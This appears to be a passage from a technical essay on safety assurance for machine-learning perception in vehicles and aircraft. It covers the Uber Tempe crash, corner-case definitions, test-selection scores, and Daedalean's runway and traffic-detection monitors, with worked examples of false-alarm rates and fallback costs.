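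In Tempe, a plausible triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The missing crossing goal and the rule that discarded earlier positions were insufficiencies of specification, if Uber's engineers had implemented the requirements as written. The operator's use of her phone resembles foreseeable misuse, although she was a trained employee, not a customer.

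Which area the scenario belonged to depends on how precisely it is described. Uber knew that people crossed streets away from crosswalks. It trained operators to watch for them and simulated them with motorised dummies on a closed course. In this general form, the scenario was in area 2, and Uber's main safeguard was the operator. But the company may not have known that its system could repeatedly reclassify a person with a bicycle and discard her tracking history each time, so that more specific scenario may have been in area 3.

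The broader description matters more for Uber's duties. A developer who knows that pedestrians cross there, and that the software does not give them a crossing goal, already knows enough to act, and waiting to discover the exact sequence of misclassifications would leave a known hazard in place. The NTSB similarly found that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk of these limitations.

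### Data requirements: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a data set, from requirements and design to collection, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers derive the data requirements from the safety requirements for the AI system and analyse how flaws in the data could lead to a hazard. They consider properties such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability.

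For a system like Uber's, a developer might require images and lidar recordings of people pushing bicycles at night, at different distances, both on and away from crosswalks. The labelling rules would need to specify one class for such a person, because if some annotators choose pedestrian and others choose bicycle, a model could learn to switch between the two. The developer should also require continuous sequences, because separate images cannot show whether the classification remains stable as the car approaches.

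Data requirements derived from safety requirements can have the same omissions. If no safety requirement mentions pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, the developers have no reason to collect examples of them, and the data set can meet its specification without them. Developers therefore also need to check the safety requirements against what operators see on the road.

### Was it a gap in the data?

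More data from unusual situations would arguably have prevented the collision. If the system had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it would have kept her earlier positions and could have predicted the crossing from them, even without the missing goal. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time.

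This simulation cannot show which software change led to the different outcome. The new software recognised Herzberg correctly, but it also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber would have had to test each change separately to measure its effect.

A rough calculation suggests that the tracking rule was a serious weakness however much data Uber had. Suppose that a system classifies an object ten times a second, is right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently. The probability of 30 correct classifications in a row is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so the system would lose some of the object's history in about a quarter of three-second approaches. At 95% accuracy, it would keep the full history in only 21% of them. Real errors tend to occur in clusters, which changes the figures, but a single error can still erase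 the history.

If better data raised the accuracy to 99.9%, 97% of histories would be unbroken. Keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changes would preserve every history, as long as the system recognised that it was still tracking the same object. It would also help with objects that no training set contains, because a system can estimate when an object will reach its lane without knowing what the object is.

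Koopman puts much more weight on training. He holds that if an automated vehicle makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition encountered something it was under-trained on. This is too broad for Tempe, where Uber's engineers had chosen to discard tracking history and delay braking. Further training of the classifier would not have changed either rule. Calling every such mistake an edge case also makes it harder to distinguish a shortage of examples from a bad requirement.

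His argument is stronger for novel combinations of familiar things. A car must respond differently to a stop sign on a fixed pole and one held by a construction worker, even if the training data contains plenty of signs, poles and people. It may proceed past the fixed sign after stopping and giving way, but at the held sign it must wait until the worker turns the sign around. A tracking rule cannot distinguish these cases, so developers need either examples of the combinations or an explicit rule for each.

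More data may not correct the behaviour either. Koopman points to a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that such faults are harder to correct with end-to-end learning, in which one model handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. Investigators could trace part of the Tempe failure to a specific rule about tracking history. In an end-to-end model, the equivalent behaviour might be spread across millions of weights, and engineers might have to change it through training even if the original mistake was in the design.

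Whichever fix they choose, developers learn little from replaying only the original crash. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find. Developers would learn more by varying the pedestrian's speed, the lighting and the object she is pushing, including objects absent from the training data. They would also force the classification to change as the car approaches, to check whether the system still predicts her path correctly when it has misclassified her.

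## Driving images: corner cases set by the model's errors

The unstable classification in Tempe was a fault of one particular system, and nobody could have found it from a list of road conditions. Some researchers therefore define a corner case as a scene that a trained model gets wrong, even if the scene is ordinary. A strange scene that the model handles correctly does not count, however many unusual parameters it has.

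Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024), in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, give the example of a cab with a picture of a person on its side. Such advertisements are common, but a detection model mistook this one for a real pedestrian. In medicine, *Toward detecting and addressing corner cases in deep learning* likewise defines corner cases as scans that a model segments wrongly, and warns that an average score across patients hides them.

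### Weighting errors by relevance

Heidecker and colleagues do not treat all errors alike, since a missed cyclist a few metres ahead matters more than one far away. Under their definition, an image *x* is a corner case if its smallest expected relevance-weighted loss exceeds a threshold:

min over *ŷ* of Σ*ᵧ* *w*(*x*, *y*, *c*) × ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) > τ.

Here *y* is a possible correct answer, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is its probability given the image. *ŷ* is an answer the model could give, and the loss ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) is the size of its error if *y* is correct. The weight *w* expresses how much an error would matter in the context *c*, such as the distance to an object or the weather. The sum covers every possible *y*, the minimum is the lowest total for any *ŷ*, and developers choose the threshold τ. The paper prints "arg min", which would return the best answer itself, but its text compares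 the loss of that answer with τ.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. In scene A, a shape 100 m away behind a fence is either a person or a post, and either error has a weight of 1. In scene B, a shape 10 m ahead in the car's lane is either a person or a plastic bag. Missing a person has a weight of 50, and braking for a bag has a weight of 5.

| | Scene A | Scene B |
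|---|---|---|
| Probability of a person | 60% | 10% |
| Weighted loss of answering "person" | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| Weighted loss of answering "post" or "bag" | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 |
| Smallest weighted loss | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Smallest unweighted loss | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With τ = 1, only scene B is a corner case. Without the weights, scene A would rank higher, because even its best answer is wrong 40% of the time. The weights also make "person" the best answer in scene B, although a bag is nine times as likely.

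The score applies to one image and does not account for how often such images occur. If scene A occurs 1,000 times for every scene B, scene A's weighted losses add up to 400 and scene B's to 4.5. A developer who ranks problems by their total would work on scene A first. Anyone who considers one missed person worse than 1,000 harmless errors needs steeper weights. Much of the safety judgement therefore lies in choosing the weights.

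Heidecker and colleagues illustrate the idea with two traffic signs, a speed limit of 30 and a ban on passing. They plot German and Scandinavian signs on a chart, with a line where the model's output changes from one class to the other. Sweden prints speed limits on yellow where Germany uses white, so a model trained in Germany may misclassify an ordinary Swedish sign. In a numerical version with two abstract classes, the unweighted loss is high all along the dividing line. Heidecker and colleagues do not regard most points along it as corner cases, and they use the weights to bring out relevant points farther away.

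### Confident errors

The formula depends less on a particular model than the idea behind it does. Heidecker and colleagues apply it to the best possible predictor, whose loss depends only on how ambiguous the image is, so retraining cannot change it. Their verbal description instead covers relevant cases that have high predictive uncertainty and should improve the model if the training data contained more of them. Once a case no longer fits this description, it becomes a common one. Their numerical example takes its probabilities from a trained classifier, which fits the verbal description better.

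However, the expected loss can be low even when the model is badly wrong, because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives the person on the cab a probability of 99%, and a false alarm has a weight of 5. The smallest expected loss is then 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, far below the threshold. With the correct label, the loss is 5. Developers can find this error in a labelled test set, but a car in service has no labels. Heidecker and colleagues recommend calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They also warn that calibration is useless if the data changes after deployment, which is when many corner cases appear.

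They sort the causes of such errors into three levels:

- The input level covers flaws in the data, such as bias, wrong labels, noise and deliberately altered images.
- The model level covers the effects of the architecture and of gaps in what the model has learned.
- The deployment level covers mismatches between training and use, poor calibration and missing sensor signals.

### From five levels to two kinds of shift

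These three levels extend an older taxonomy that describes the scene instead of the model. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) redefines the older taxonomy's five levels as shifts away from the training data. A semantic corner case is a shift in meaning, usually a new object in part of an otherwise familiar image. A co-variate corner case is a shift in the appearance of the whole image, with familiar objects in it.

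| Older level | Example | Category in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Overexposure or dead pixels | Appearance |
| Domain | Fog, or streets in another country | Appearance |
| Object | An unfamiliar animal | Meaning |
| Scene | Known objects in an unusual place or number | Meaning, or no corner case if the model ignores location |
| Scenario | A child running out from behind a parked car | Partly outside both, because one image lacks the necessary context |

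Schmidt and colleagues object that the older examples reflect what people find unusual. They point out that *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's automated driving systems operated only in traffic jams. They also consider relevance weights ambiguous and too dependent on a specific model.

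One definition of a corner case is an image and label whose joint probability in the training data is close to zero. Adding foggy images to the training set therefore stops fog from being a corner case, even if the model still handles fog badly. The definition also needs a measure of similarity and a threshold, because a new photograph almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel.

### Experiments on street images

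Schmidt and colleagues trained a model on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather. To detect shifts in appearance, they averaged the model's activations (the outputs of its internal units) into one list of numbers per image. They measured how common similar lists were among the training images, using either the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour or a mixture of bell curves. For comparison, they also averaged the per-pixel uncertainty of two models that can flag unknown objects, U3HS and Prior2Former.

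The table gives the chance that each method rates a shifted image as more unusual than an ordinary Cityscapes image. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | Mixture of bell curves | U3HS uncertainty | Prior2Former uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| A2D2 (German roads) | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 99.1% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
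| Foggy Cityscapes | 84.5% | 50.2% | 66.0% |

In the U3HS result for Indian roads, the model was usually more certain than on the kind of street it had learned from, so a model's uncertainty can be misleading. The near-perfect scores in the first column may partly reflect different cameras. A2D2 also shows German roads, yet it was as easy to detect as snow or night. Foggy Cityscapes was the hardest to detect, and it adds artificial fog to the original photographs, so the camera and the streets stay the same.

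Schmidt and colleagues then tested whether fog that is hard to detect is also less harmful. They measured how well the areas that each model labelled overlapped with the correct ones:

| Approximate visibility | Detection of fog | Prior2Former overlap | U3HS overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Detection improved as the damage grew, but three levels of one condition are weak evidence, because almost any measure that responds to fog would show the same pattern. The experiment does not test whether the score can find the particular images on which a model fails.

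Another experiment added fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. In the densest fog, the average precision of U3HS on the obstacles fell from 55.8% to 50.1%, while that of Prior2Former rose from 66.6% to 69.6%. The fog therefore made the same images harder for U3HS and slightly easier for Prior2Former, as expected under the error-based view. The effect also depends on the task, since Prior2Former became worse at labelling whole scenes as the fog thickened.

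The detector also responded more strongly to larger white boxes and stronger noise. Schmidt and colleagues left out boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image because the detector did not find them reliably. In a full-size Cityscapes image, a box of that size is about 121 by 121 pixels, large enough to hide a distant pedestrian. For shifts in meaning, they show only a few examples, including a frisbee and a bear, and cite earlier work for measurements.

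### Surprise scores

Developers with many unlabelled images must choose which to label first. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed choosing images by how much a model's activations on them differ from its activations on the training data, expecting the model to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs.

The likelihood-based score is −log *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the estimated density of training activations around those of the new image, so an image in a sparse region scores high. The distance-based score is *a*/*b*. Suppose a model classifies a new image as a speed limit sign. Then *a* is the distance from the new image's activations to those of the nearest training image in that class, and *b* is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. If *b* is 4, the score is 1.5 when *a* is 6 and 0.25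 when *a* is 1. The distance-based score works only for classification, because it compares classes and an output such as a steering angle has none.

Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, adapt the distance-based score to a broader definition, which counts an image as a corner case if a small change to it can lead to a wrong answer, even if the model classifies the original correctly. They point out that a rare image can get a score near zero if the training set contains one very similar to it. One of their remedies is to measure the distance to the centre of several neighbours.

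The evidence on whether surprise finds real failures is mixed. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, ranked test inputs by various scores and measured how early the misclassified ones appeared. A random order scores about 50%, and higher is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the distance-based score reached 61.2%. Ranking images by the model's highest class probability, lowest first, reached 70.8%. This simpler method also did better on handwritten digits, where it took about one second and the distance-based score took almost 18 minutes.

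Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, found the opposite order. They selected 50 to 200 inputs at a time from sets of digits, film reviews and Android apps. The selections averaged 125 inputs, of which 105 were misclassified when chosen by the distance-based score, 59 when chosen by a score based on class probabilities, and about 16 when chosen at random. The studies used different implementations and measures. Weiss and Tonella ranked the whole test set, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the top-ranked inputs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

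The results were much weaker on driving images. Zhang and colleagues tested the likelihood-based score on steering models in eight settings. Selecting images by this score found about 45 errors on average, compared with 38 for random selection and 66 for choosing images that activated many of the model's units. The averages include results at a tolerance of 0°, at which almost every steering estimate counts as an error. In three settings, the score found fewer errors than random selection did.

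Finding errors is also different from finding useful training data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained classifiers with inputs selected by the distance-based score, accuracy fell by an average of 0.28 percentage points. Drops of 23 and 28 points on two malware datasets lowered the average. On digits, accuracy rose, but usually by less than with random inputs. Heidecker and colleagues' verbal description of corner cases requires that more such data should improve the model, so many of the selected errors would not qualify.

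### Using errors alongside an ODD-based list

Defining corner cases by the model's errors can reveal hazards that parameter lists miss. A cab carrying an advertisement may be well inside every range of the operational design domain, and such cabs may be common, so neither a boundary-based nor a rarity-based search would find it. Weighting errors by relevance also directs effort towards those that could injure someone.

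The main weakness of defining corner cases by the model's errors, for safety assurance, is that the list changes with the model. Suppose the first version of a detector fails on 40 test images. After retraining, it fails on 25, including ten that the first version handled correctly. A report that covered only the first version's corner cases would show 25 of the 40 fixed and omit the ten new failures. To recognise the errors, developers also need labels or a substitute such as uncertainty or surprise, which can miss confident mistakes. Nobody can list a model's errors before the model exists, so a requirement for the first data set cannot include them.

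Developers can avoid much of this problem by using errors to supplement an ODD-based list. They can collect the first data set from the list and fix the relevance weights and the threshold before training. After training, they look for a common cause among the failures and turn it into a requirement that does not mention the model, such as "include people printed on vehicles, at distances from 5 to 50 m". In the example above, they would keep all 50 images that either version failed on and test every retrained version on them, because a later version could fail on an old case. They would still need new images for the final test.

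Even the combined list contains only failures on images that someone has collected or simulated. If the test set has no cabs with advertisements, testing will not reveal whether the model would handle one badly on the road.

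## Aircraft cameras: safe behaviour on unfamiliar input

When a camera delivers an image that the model cannot handle, the system must detect the problem in flight and respond safely. Two systems from Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, show how this can work. One finds a runway and guides the aircraft towards it. The other looks for nearby aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position.

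EASA and Daedalean studied both in two projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). EASA published the first report, on landing, in March 2020. It proposed a "W-shaped" development process, which adds data management and checks on training to the usual steps of design and testing. The second project, on traffic detection, ended in May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a reissued report, presents its results. Both projects informed EASA's later guidance, and the 2024 Concept Paper includes the landing system as a use case.

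### From the camera to the guidance

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe the landing system in detail. It works in five steps:

1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second.
2. A first neural network looks for runways, and conventional software tracks them from image to image.
3. A second network receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the selected runway. It describes the runway's outline in six numbers, such as the coordinates of the point where the two sides would meet, and estimates their uncertainty.
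4. A geometric formula converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, using the runway's width from a database.
5. A filter predicts the current position from earlier ones and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The more uncertain the measurement, the less weight it gets.

The design also includes an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for each network. The fallback is to withhold guidance, which leaves the landing to the pilot or, in an autonomous aircraft, to another system.

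The traffic system is similar. Its software cuts each image into 512-by-512-pixel tiles, and a network draws boxes around any aircraft in them. A tracker treats a new detection as tentative until later frames confirm it. If the network misses a confirmed aircraft in a few frames, the tracker extrapolates its path.

### One outlier frame

The landing system's operational design domain (ODD) allows a roll of up to 30°. Suppose a gust rolls the aircraft to 35° for half a second, during which the camera takes three frames. A monitor that reads the roll angle from the inertial sensors can reject these frames before either network processes them. The filter then extrapolates from earlier frames, with growing uncertainty, until the wings are level again. A small aircraft flying at 35 metres per second covers less than 18 metres in half a second, so the pilot might not notice the gap. If the roll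 lasted ten seconds, the system would have to remove the guidance and alert the pilot.

Without the monitor, the first network may still find the tilted runway. The second network outputs six numbers whatever the crop contains, and the formula converts them into a position even if they are wrong. The filter is then the last protection. It gives a wrong measurement little weight if the network outputs a high uncertainty, but a wrong measurement with a low uncertainty can pull the guidance off course.

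Daedalean flew the system in Florida with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in March 2021. The OOD detectors were unfinished, so they were switched off. In sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could run the first network only every 1.4 seconds. The second flight continued past sunset, although the ODD requires the sun to be at least 5° above the horizon. The system gave useful guidance on one approach in very low light, but did not find the runway on the final landing. FAA pilots also reported that, in the evening, it failed to detect a runway they could see. In the dark, guidance stopped because the system failed to detect the runway, not because a monitor detected the low light.

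### Three checks

An ODD monitor compares measured parameters with their permitted ranges. Its rules are simple enough to verify, but it needs a sensor or another source for each parameter. The sun's elevation can be calculated from the time and the aircraft's position, but visibility towards the runway is harder to obtain.

An OOD detector scores how unusual an image is compared with the training images, using either the image itself or the network's internal activations. Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for detectors that use the image itself. They call detectors that use activations "out-of-model-scope monitors", because unusual activations can come from an unusual image or from the model misinterpreting an ordinary one.

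| Input | ODD monitor | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Yes, if a source supplies the parameter | Only if the image looks unusual |
| Edge case | Can warn near a limit, but misses rare values elsewhere | Possibly, if the training set had few examples |
| Feasible corner case | Only with a rule for the combination | Possibly, if the training set had few examples |
| Infeasible corner case | Only with a rule for the dependency | Only if the image looks unusual |
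| Inlier | No | Rarely, because the image is often normal |
| Singular point | Only if developers have listed it | Usually not |
| Novelty | No | Only if it leaves a trace in the image |
| OOD data inside the ODD | No | Yes, apart from misses |
| Nominal data that the model gets wrong | No | Sometimes, from activations |

An independent cross-check compares the system's answer, or one of its inputs, with another sensor or with known geometry. It can expose an error in any of these categories if the second source is right, but it fails if both sources share the error. It also cannot identify an unusual input that the system happens to answer correctly.

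Two cases from the Florida flights show how the checks differ. While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. An OOD detector might accept such an image because it looks like a runway, but a map would show that there is no runway there. At Vero Beach, two parallel runways were in view, and the system could not establish a track on the right one. Both were real runways, so the image may have looked normal and the flight may have been within the ODD ranges. The system gave no guidance because its own uncertainty was too high.

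The third case resembles an inlier. The database gave a slightly wrong width for one runway, and the system underestimated its distance from the runway and its height above it. If the recorded width is 5% too small, a runway 1,000 metres away appears to be 950 metres away. The height shrinks by the same proportion, so the approach angle stays correct and checking it would not reveal the error. Satellite navigation could reveal the wrong distance if its own error is small enough.

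Known runway geometry can help detect errors if the network measures more values than are needed to calculate the camera's position and orientation. These have six unknowns, and the four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates. Software can calculate the best-fitting position and orientation, predict where the corners should appear, and compare these points with the network's output. A corner in the wrong place will usually not fit. Daedalean's second network outputs exactly six numbers, so every set corresponds to some position and orientation, leaving no extra values for this check. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided the corners because trees can hide them and a small error in one can greatly change the estimated height.

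### An OOD score step by step

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, far too many for most statistical tests of whether it is unusual. A detector therefore reduces the image to a few values. Dario and colleagues use a simple method for runway images:

1. Calculate the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges for every training image.
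2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. Choose a cut-off, such as the most extreme 1% of values, which gives a permitted interval for each property.
4. Calculate the same four properties for each new image, and reject the image if any of them is outside its interval.

Suppose the detector permits a brightness from 0.30 to 0.70 and an edge amount from 0.05 to 0.20. A foggy image with a brightness of 0.65 passes the first test, but fog blurs outlines, so its edge amount is only 0.03 and the detector rejects it.

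An image that fails such a test is unusual in that property, but an image can pass and still be unfamiliar. For example, a snowman on the runway would hardly change any of the four values. Cima and colleagues recommend also measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, since a dark aircraft in front of a dark hillside can be invisible even when the overall contrast is good. They also warn against relying on automatic correction. Software can brighten a dark image until it passes the brightness test, but it cannot restore details the camera never recorded.

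The activation monitor in the same study uses values from near the end of the network. For every correct detection in the training set, the developers record these values as a point. They group nearby points and draw a box around each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose point lies outside all the boxes.

### False alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare

A detector can make two kinds of error: a false alarm on a familiar frame and a miss on an unfamiliar one. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In a million frames:

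| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar frames | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 familiar frames | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. The detector is fairly accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar frames, but familiar frames are so much more common that their false alarms far outnumber the real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 familiar frames.

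Daedalean's landing system is designed to guide aircraft from 2 nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. At 35 metres per second this takes 90 seconds, or 540 frames. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would raise about 27 false alarms per approach, so the system cannot withdraw its guidance every time a single frame triggers an alarm.

### Combining frames over time

Developers can require several alarms within a short time before the system reacts. Suppose it reacts only if at least four of the six frames in one second trigger the detector, and that in one second out of 10,000, all six frames are unfamiliar. If the errors in different frames are independent, the system detects 99.8% of the unfamiliar seconds and raises a false alarm in only 0.0086% of the others. About 54% of its alarms are then real, compared with 0.2% if it reacts to single frames. This requirement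 delays the reaction by up to a second.

Consecutive frames are rarely independent, because they show almost the same scene. If an oddly coloured field next to the runway triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably trigger another a sixth of a second later. Suppose the false-alarm rate per frame is still 5%, but in 1% of seconds a feature like this field triggers false alarms in all six frames. The four-out-of-six rule cannot remove these alarms, and only about 1% of the alarms are real.

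The same limit applies to averaging the scores. If each pair of frames has a correlation of ρ, then *n* frames reduce the random variation as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent frames would. For ρ = 0.8, six frames are worth 1.2 independent ones, and 60 frames are worth only 1.24. A faster camera therefore adds little. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point about test data: a million images take 46 hours of flight at six frames per second and only nine hours at 30, but the faster recording is less diverse.

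Cima and colleagues distinguish two patterns of error over time. An isolated error, for example at a discontinuity in the model, may disappear when a single pixel changes, so the model is probably right on the next frame and a filter can smooth out the error. An error caused by too little training data tends to persist, because the next frame shows the same poorly covered conditions. Filters usually assume that errors are uncorrelated between frames, so they are least reliable on the inputs that an OOD detector is supposed to find. Developers therefore need to measure errors separately in different parts of the ODD and collect more data where errors persist.

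### Measured performance on runway images

Cima and colleagues describe monitors without reporting how well they perform. Dario and colleagues (2026) measured three of them on 2,212 synthetic images from the first version of the LARD runway dataset. A small detection network made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard for the position of the box. The following rates come from dividing their results by the number of wrong and correct images:

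| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD (aircraft position and orientation) | 23% | 20% |
| OOD (four image properties) | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and activations | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would do about as well as either of the first two. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the domain even if the model handles them. The activation monitor was clearly better than chance, but it missed four out of five errors.

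Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since three monitors that rejected images at random would give much the same result. Dario and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system.

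The OOD monitor's high false-alarm rate may partly come from a narrow training set. If each of its four tests excludes 1% of the training images, together they exclude at most 4%, but the monitor rejected 19% of the test images. The training images showed only 22 runways, and the test images showed 79 others, so many ordinary airports may have looked unusual.

Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the test images:

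| Disturbance | Images with an error | OOD monitor: wrong / correct answers rejected | Activation monitor: wrong / correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor detected severe disturbances almost perfectly but could not identify which images the model would get wrong. In dense fog, the model was right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. The activation monitor did worst in strong noise, probably because it checks the boxes the model draws and has nothing to check when the model misses the runway entirely.

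Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network on images from *LARD 2.0* to locate the four corners of a runway, then broke its activations down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns respond to runway edges or markings, and others to the look of a particular image source. Their monitor checks for 34 of these patterns and accepts an image only if enough of them are present.

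A randomly chosen image with a runway received a better score than one without a runway 96% of the time. Valentin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 80% of the images without a runway, and one with 1% false alarms about 56%. The test was also relatively easy, because the images to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, on which no model could have succeeded. The test did not measure whether the monitor can recognise images that contain a runway but lead to a wrong position.

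A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this to a network that locates known points on the runway, which a second step uses to calculate the aircraft's position. Such estimates need checking against real errors. When Balduzzi and colleagues did this, they found that Daedalean's combined networks overestimated their uncertainty. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could lead a system to withhold good guidance.

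### Unfamiliar input and wrong answers

These results support a common objection that OOD detection measures unfamiliarity when error is what matters. For example, Daedalean's traffic detector once classified a traffic cone as a helicopter, possibly because its training images included a type of helicopter with a cone-like part under the rotor. The image's brightness and contrast would not have revealed the mistake.

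One reply is that the evidence for a model's performance holds only for inputs like those in its tests. Cima and colleagues treat OOD detection as a check that an input is of this kind. The model may be right 71% of the time in dense fog, but neither the pilot nor a developer who has never tested it in fog knows this. Withholding the answer is then a reasonable precaution. Once developers have measured the model's performance in fog, they can use the result to decide whether to withhold its answers there, and perhaps add fog to the ODD.

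Another approach is to look for errors directly, using activations, uncertainty or a cross-check. Dario and colleagues recommend judging activation monitors by whether they catch wrong answers, and leaving clearly abnormal images to an OOD monitor that runs first. Running the OOD monitor first makes sense because a disturbance that confuses the model can also distort the activations the second monitor relies on. However, this order does not reduce the number of usable images the OOD monitor rejects. Where withholding an answer has serious consequences, an OOD alarm could instead trigger a cross-check against a second source, and the system would withdraw its guidance only if that source disagreed or was unavailable.

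### The cost of fallback

How dangerous a lost answer is depends on whether anyone knows that it is missing. Cima and colleagues rate the loss of traffic detection for two uses, one in which the system advises a pilot and one in which it supplies a fully autonomous aircraft:

| Warning given? | Another aircraft on a collision course? | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Minor | Minor |
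| Yes | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| No | No | Major | Hazardous |
| No | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot on board, a warning lowers the severity rating of the most serious case from hazardous to minor. The ratings assume that the pilot is ready to look for traffic and stays as alert as they would be without the system. That assumption is optimistic, given how little the operator in Tempe watched the road. In an autonomous aircraft, a warning helps only if another system can avoid the collision in time.

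If the guidance stops 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, a pilot landing at 35 metres per second has only 16 seconds before reaching it. Going around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) is a normal manoeuvre, but it takes fuel and attention, and the next approach may be through the same fog. With the correlated false alarms in the example above, the system would withdraw its guidance almost once per approach on average. A pilot who has seen dozens of unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them or switch the system off, and then would not benefit from a real warning.

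Some engineers hope that a simple, trusted monitor and fallback will let them use a complex model with weaker assurance. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system that another team built this way. A network follows the centreline, and a monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network, or if an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects the image. That team did not trust the OOD detector enough to make safety depend on it.

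Cima and colleagues accept this design for some tasks but reject it as a general substitute for assurance of the model. Stopping may be safe on a taxiway but not on an active runway. Recognising a dangerous situation, such as another aircraft ahead, can be as hard as the task the monitor supervises. Switching to the fallback can also cause unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor detects the model's failures without making them less frequent. They therefore argue that the network, the tracker and the OOD detector together need a high assurance level, and that adding a fallback should not lower it.

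A more recent paper for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), analyses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown, when there is very little time for a fallback. The analysis is at the most demanding assurance level and covers one scenario with a human who can override the autopilot and one without. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings. Comparing the three could reveal a dirty lens, but low sun ahead could dazzle all of them at once. The aircraft would then need to steer using another source, such as inertial sensors, for the few seconds until the cameras recover or it stops.

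## Collision avoidance: stopping when the domain is covered

A collision-avoidance system that works with a few measured numbers is easier to check than one that works with camera images, because developers can divide its whole operational design domain (ODD) into cells and stop collecting data when every feasible cell holds enough. Camera images are harder to cover this way because no short list of parameters fully describes them.

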